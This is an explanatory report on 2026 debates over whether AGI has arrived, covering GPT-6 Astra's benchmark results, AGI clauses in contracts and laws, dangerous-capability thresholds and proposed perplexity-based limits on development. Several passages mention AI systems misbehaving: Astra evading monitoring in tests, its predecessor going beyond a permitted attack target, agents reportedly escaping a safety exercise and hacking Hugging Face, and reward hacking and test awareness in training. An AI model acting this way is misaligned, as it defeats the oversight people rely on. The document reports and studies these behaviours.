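In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It scores a definition on five criteria for how well it can decide a public dispute, then asks who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. He tried it on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he got these verdicts:

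| What the definition measures | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Level on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labour |

People who take a sixth position, that AGI isn't a useful category, decline to say whether it has arrived. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them himself, and he says other people need to repeat the exercise before anyone relies on it. Readers can use his questions about authorship and profit to tell when a claim needs an outside check, but not to show that it is false.

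### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He also welcomed them to that era. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as more of a concept connected with the company's mission.

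Brockman was no more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said Astra, its predecessor or its successor would probably cross most people's threshold for AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that calling something the start of an era is a historical claim, which people may be able to judge only in retrospect.

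Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre, who had called the town of Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had a financial interest in the claim, because Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

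TechSpot (2026) noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first time, he counted an AI agent as AGI if it could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. According to The Next Web, Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". As Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, complained to Information Age, it is unclear which humans the phrase refers to, or what AGI must be smarter at.

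The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests that others had proposed, from Turing's to Nilsson's. The results were very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. It scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The society found no generally accepted test of AGI, and it had no direct results for Astra on several of the proposed tests.

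It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI had then used Astra to translate it into a computer-checkable form and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

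Astra didn't stand out on overall scores either. In the comparison published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and OpenAI's previous model scored 60.9. Three Claude models scored higher than Astra, led by Fable 5.1 with 65.7, so they would have had a better claim to be AGI if that index were the test.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic work, and the company's GDPval test measures something close to that. But OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later did not meet Epoch's employee standard on any of the tasks. Those tasks cover only one employer's work, but the result counts against the claim that Astra met the charter's definition.

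### 62.7% or 99.9%

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar video games from Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize. The leading models had scored below 1% on it in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because testers ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use.

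A game takes many moves, so the model has to carry information from one request to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness lets it keep only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, including how well they decide what to write down. OpenAI's harness shows how well Astra plays with the memory that its developer provides. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago while playing the games, so OpenAI's harness is a fairer comparison with people in this respect. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

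The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Across all settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's. Astra could evidently learn the games, and much of its difficulty with the standard harness came from having to reconstruct its earlier reasoning from notes.

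The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right. The harness explains the difference between the scores, but it supplies memory, not a method for solving the games.

With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient, and it admitted that it was wrong. It still didn't call Astra AGI, although it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it didn't move the threshold after seeing the result. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much human work lacks.

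### Ten tasks

Marcus rejected Huang's announcement as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. He had already agreed to a test of his own. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

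- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four would stretch the most able people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

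If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take only about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids the problem with the Loebner condition on Metaculus, which can stay unmet simply because no company wants to try.

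The bet's threshold is well above the level of a typical person. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a definition that requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. But the bet is older than that definition, so Marcus didn't invent it in response to Astra. A fairer complaint is that he had endorsed two standards and judged Astra by the harder one.

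On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. That claim already relied on a strict reading of the tasks, and the Navier–Stokes proof soon made it harder to defend for scientific discovery. Astra's work on checking the proof is also relevant to the last task, although the bet requires success on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030.

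### Who expected different events?

Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute gives mixed results when applied to these arguments:

| Parties | What is left without the word "AGI"? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Bach | Little about present models, which are broad and need enormous amounts of text |
| Ball and Cotra | Whether Opus 4.5 outperformed people at most paid work |
| Brockman and ARC Prize | Almost nothing, as both accept the scores and call Astra a major advance |
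| Marcus and Brundage | Whether AI will be able to do eight named tasks by the end of 2027 |

Marcus and Brundage, the pair who agreed on what would count as general intelligence, also have the clearest disagreement about the future. The computer scientist Toby Walsh came close to making a testable claim when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every simple thing an eight-year-old can, but he gave no examples and set no deadline.

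Whether someone says AGI has arrived can be a misleading guide to how much they expect from AI. Huang said in March that AGI existed, but that 100,000 of the agents he had in mind could not build Nvidia. Cotra denied that AGI existed, but thought that within ten years AI would probably be able to run the whole chip industry without people. The two statements are compatible, because Huang was talking about the agents available at the time. But someone who heard only whether each thought AGI existed would probably guess that Huang expected more from AI than Cotra did.

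### A vague boundary or an incoherent idea?

Brockman recalled in the Stratechery interview that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested that this hasn't happened because any vague boundary looks vaguer up close. The edge of a forest looks sharp from an aeroplane, but someone walking towards it finds a few scattered trees, then more. In 2007 no program was close to human level by any definition, so it hardly mattered which definition people used. If Irving is right, the confusion should fade once AI is well past every proposed threshold.

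Others think the concept was never coherent. Johnson argues that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Aguilera Briones says AGI resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which are common in politics, art and morality. People use such terms to express approval as well as to describe. On this view, competent speakers will keep disagreeing whatever the evidence, so better AI won't settle the argument over AGI.

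Vagueness alone doesn't fully explain the confusion. People who disagree about who counts as tall can still agree about which of two people is taller, but they may not agree about which of two systems is closer to AGI. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but loses to it by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Which of them is closer to AGI depends on which abilities matter more, and getting closer to the boundary doesn't settle that. Irving's explanation accounts better for the timing of the confusion, since people had dozens of definitions in 2007 but argued about them much less.

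The concept still has some fairly clear cases. A pocket calculator fails every serious definition, and a machine that beat the best people at every task on every list would pass nearly all of them. But people can disagree about a system just past a vague boundary, and they can disagree indefinitely about a contested concept. The disagreement about Astra therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, although Huxiu's article argues that it does because crossing the threshold would have ended the dispute.

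### Did the verdict change anyone's view of the danger?

Although AGI is step 1 of the standard risk argument, accepting Astra as AGI didn't go along with more worry about the later steps. Huang accepted the label and looked forward to 400,000 more chips. Marcus rejected it, but doubted that the world was ready for the model and was troubled that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. According to The Next Web, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In July, before Astra, he had signed an open letter asking the American government to pace AI development. Brockman connected the "AGI era" with a greater need for safety work, but he wasn't sure which model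 marked its beginning. Both men were discussing caution rather than the chance of catastrophe, so their remarks don't show whether anyone's estimate of that chance changed.

OpenAI's launch post, which never called Astra AGI, gives better evidence about the model's risks than that label does. Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Without its safeguards, it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers. It was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring when testers asked it to. But in a test built around difficult or impossible tasks, it never went beyond the target it had permission to attack, while its predecessor did so 48% of the time. Because of the cybersecurity findings, OpenAI made the public version refuse to write working exploits.

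## Definitions in contracts, laws and development limits, 2018 to 2026

In March 2026, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft. When Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that September, it did not change what OpenAI owed anyone. People can argue about AGI while leaving the term vague, but once a payment or a ban depends on it, somebody has to decide whether it applies, and whoever loses by that decision has a reason to contest it.

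### The AGI clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". In July 2019 Microsoft invested in the company, which agreed in return to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's wording was a poor basis for such a clause, since a court would have had to decide whether "most" referred to tasks, wages or workers.

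A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced the phrase with a profit threshold. According to documents The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This is a bad definition of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion over many years from a mediocre chatbot with advertisements, while a machine that does every job could earn no profit if competition pushed its price down to its running cost. The phrase "able to generate" also meant that somebody would have to forecast the profits. The definition made more sense as a commercial term, because investors would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them what it had promised.

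Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried it would do so prematurely. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published also limited the effect of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI.

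The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it could not act until OpenAI made one. The announcement did not specify who would choose the panel or what definition it would apply. Like the forecasters who had to predict what Nick Bostrom would call AGI, anyone forecasting the panel's verdict would have had to predict other people's judgment, but without knowing who the judges were.

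In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their October terms still stood. Two months later they dropped the condition. Under the new agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The companies said the change was for simplicity and "greater predictability", and did not mention any problem with the definition. But the change replaced a panel verdict that nobody could have predicted with a date and a cap that an accountant can check.

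The 2019 clause denied an investor commercial rights to a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone's benefit. The new terms provide more certainty but remove that protection. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds, although it is no longer exclusive.

### General-purpose models and computing thresholds

A definition in law is harder to revise than one in a contract between two parties. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, avoids the term AGI and regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition requires breadth but not autonomy, and it does not compare models with people.

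The term "significant generality" in the EU's AI Act is vague, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even if its training took more. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to test for serious dangers and report serious incidents.

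A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the number becomes a worse guide to ability as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026.

This has already become a practical problem in the United States, where laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than this, including some that were the most capable of their time. Since June, Anthropic has urged legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25. That would bring some of these models under the rules, but further efficiency gains would make the new threshold less effective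 in the same way.

### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

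This is close to Bostrom's definition, and it clearly excludes today's products. But a ban on development has to apply before the machine exists, and developers may not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. If regulators wait until a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything, the ban will already have failed to prevent it.

Legislators can sometimes avoid this problem by regulating something else. A March 2026 draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted the statement's demand but would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres. It therefore needed a definition of a data centre, which is much easier to write. The draft also quoted a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not specify how to measure power.

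Six months later, Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. A summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits.

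| Document | What a system must do | Consequence | Would GPT-6.2 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Perform a wide range of tasks competently | Documentation, and safety duties for the largest models | Yes |
| 2025 statement | Significantly outperform all humans at essentially everything cognitive | Prohibition until there is consensus and public support | No |
| 2026 bill, first definition | Match human performance across a broad range | Permanent ban | Arguably |

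In November 2026 the magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The first definition strongly supports this objection, because "match" and "a broad range" describe something much nearer to ordinary definitions of AGI than to superintelligence, and the summary doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with. Chen and his co-authors had already argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence, so a prosecutor could cite experts. The words about easy modification extend the ban further. For example, a different harness sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a court would have to decide whether such a change is "easy".

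The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, and it doesn't depend on what "general" means. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The precursor traits are a reasonable answer, since regulators can look for them in weaker systems. However, any trait that appears early enough to be a useful warning will also appear in systems that most people would not call superintelligent, so a law that bans precursors will cover some of those systems too.

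The sponsors may see that as the purpose of the bill. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Anyone who thinks such agents are already too dangerous will want a definition that includes them. If the sponsors hold this view, their dispute with *Reason* is partly about whether governments should stop existing systems, and they would still disagree about that if the bill never used the word "superintelligence".

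The EU can use a broad definition because, for most models, it only requires paperwork, whereas a developer wrongly included under the American bill would have to abandon the product.

### When advice depends on the definition

Definitions can influence policy before anyone drafts a law. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on policy exercises in which participants' recommendations varied with their definitions of AGI. This is unsurprising, since an official who pictures AGI as a cheap remote worker has reason to think about unemployment insurance, while one who pictures an automated weapons designer will think about guarding laboratories. They could find each other's advice foolish even if they agreed about what any particular machine can do.

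Advice would have differed even with an agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that two people who accept the same forecast can still make different decisions because their aims and tolerance for risk differ. It recommends that governments agree in advance on observable triggers for changing their plans. Its examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger is fairly easy to test, but the second is ambiguous in the same way as "most economically valuable work", because half of AI research could mean half the hours, tasks or results.

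### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies had begun to use triggers of this kind in 2023. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" that September, OpenAI published a "preparedness framework" in December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. These documents list abilities that could cause great harm, mainly in biology, computer security and AI research, and the safeguards a company should have when a model reaches each one. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A company can test for this without deciding whether the model is AGI.

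OpenAI applied such a threshold to gpt-oss-120b, a model it released in 2025. Anyone can download and retrain the model, so testing the released version would have revealed little about what criminals could do with it. OpenAI therefore retrained the model as an attacker might, to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. The company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach "High" in either area.

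OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of openly available models, and found that it would not, because existing open models already came close on most tests. The fixed threshold matters too, because this comparison measures what one release adds. If every developer reasons this way, a long series of small additions could still take open models past a dangerous level.

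These frameworks made arguments about risk much easier to test. They also let a company act on one danger without waiting for the others, as OpenAI did when Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity.

The effect of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends heavily on where the company sets the thresholds. OpenAI writes them, runs most of the tests and can revise both. An early critique, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but said that parts of it were vague and that its critical thresholds seemed too high. It added that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

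A list of separate abilities also omits any that nobody anticipated. A model might stay just below every threshold and still be dangerous because it combines moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and planning. The word "general" was meant to capture this breadth, which a list of dangerous abilities does not measure. Thresholds for AI research come closest to measuring it, since a model that can do such research might acquire the other abilities later. But Anthropic's twofold speed-up threshold proved hard to apply, even after METR had spent weeks inside the company.

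### A single number for general intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using the quality of a program's predictions as a guide to its general ability, a measure that might register abilities nobody was looking for. The proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), rests on the claim that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data.

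Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss for that step is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two models predict the last three words of "the old dog slept soundly":

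| Actual next word | Model A's probability | A's loss | Model B's probability | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| slept | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| soundly | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **3** | | **2** |

Model B is the better predictor. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, so it is 8 for A and 4 for B. A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words, and B's to a choice among four. Developers usually use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.

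overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47%. That sounds like a modest improvement. Most tokens are easy to predict, though, and the remaining errors may be concentrated in places where the model would need to understand an argument or a program.

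OpenAI's pretraining loss has also begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the company's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's newest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 pace, its successors would reach that range in two and a half to four months, compared with about a year and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of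 monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A forecast of when a model will reach 0.70 can be tested, but there is no testable forecast of what will happen then, because Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The complaint applies to everyone who expects more ability from lower loss, including people who fear that ability. It also supports caution, since a limit on a general measure is most useful when nobody can list the specific dangers in advance.

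### "Model IQ" without a human score

Sam Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

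An important weakness of the comparison with IQ is that an IQ score measures a person relative to other people, with 100 as the average, while loss has no suitable human average. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could not do a person's job. A limit based on loss can compare one model with another, but a limit set "relative to people" needs some other test.

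### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses in return and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit was that it doesn't account for the second stage of training, in which developers reward models for solving problems and behaving well.

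The figures he used, as 机器之心 reports them, compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A regulator who wants to cap ability needs an upper bound on it, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

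Mowshowitz noticed the same thing in OpenAI's chart, where loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If general intelligence were defined by loss, OpenAI's models hardly became more intelligent in that time, although they went from failing at many school problems to winning mathematics medals. A limit on dangerous systems has to cover both intelligence and trained skill, even if Chollet might accept a distinction between them.

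Kaplan also argued that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe, because companies would compensate with heavier later training, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. He cited evidence he called preliminary, misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this but thought that better models would also make better monitors.

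### Gaming and comparing the number

Companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. 机器之心 lists several methods from Kaplan's reply, such as changing how training winds down or adding other training objectives, that might raise the loss without hurting the finished product. Customers don't choose a product for its low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. But to make a model look worse on a broad set of useful tasks, the company would have to make the product worse or lie.

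That argument is strongest for products on sale. The models most likely to speed up AI research are the ones that companies keep for internal use, where there are no customers to disappoint. To address this, Kaplan proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Those evaluators could also check whether a company has manipulated the loss, so the two measures may differ less in this respect than they first appear to.

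Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures on its own data and in its own units. The gap between Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is therefore meaningless. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 12 on a sentence, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into six, their losses per token are 3 and 2, although they predict the sentence equally well.

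OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct, and they were right, since a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Finding shared test data is harder. OpenAI used its own private code, which it would be unlikely to give competitors, and companies could train on any public text. An independent body with access to every company's models could test them all on the same secret data. Of the objections to a shared limit, this one looks the most likely to have a technical solution.

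### How much would a cap slow progress?

Vladimir Ivanov estimated the effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their loss on text written after their training, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date.

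At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress without any fall in loss was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If a cap slowed the leading companies by the same proportion, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's decision to use only code.

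Ivanov doubts whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, and it could be too high or too low. Under a cap, companies would move money and computing power into later training, so progress at a fixed loss could speed up. OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that a cap might at times slow progress very little. But developers of open models can learn from the answers of stronger closed models, and they would gain less from this if the closed models were also capped.

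A cap would also leave companies free to keep improving their methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies would accumulate unused advances, so progress could jump when the limit ended or when somebody stole the methods. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models.

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a broad capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly tracks the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they can give conflicting results, so a rule would have to specify whether a company must stop when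 any measure passes its limit or only when all of them do.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that needs no measure of intelligence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anyone with access to its records can check whether it waited. Its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the rule delays only the extra help the new model would have given. Somebody still has to decide which models are new and capable enough for the rule to apply.
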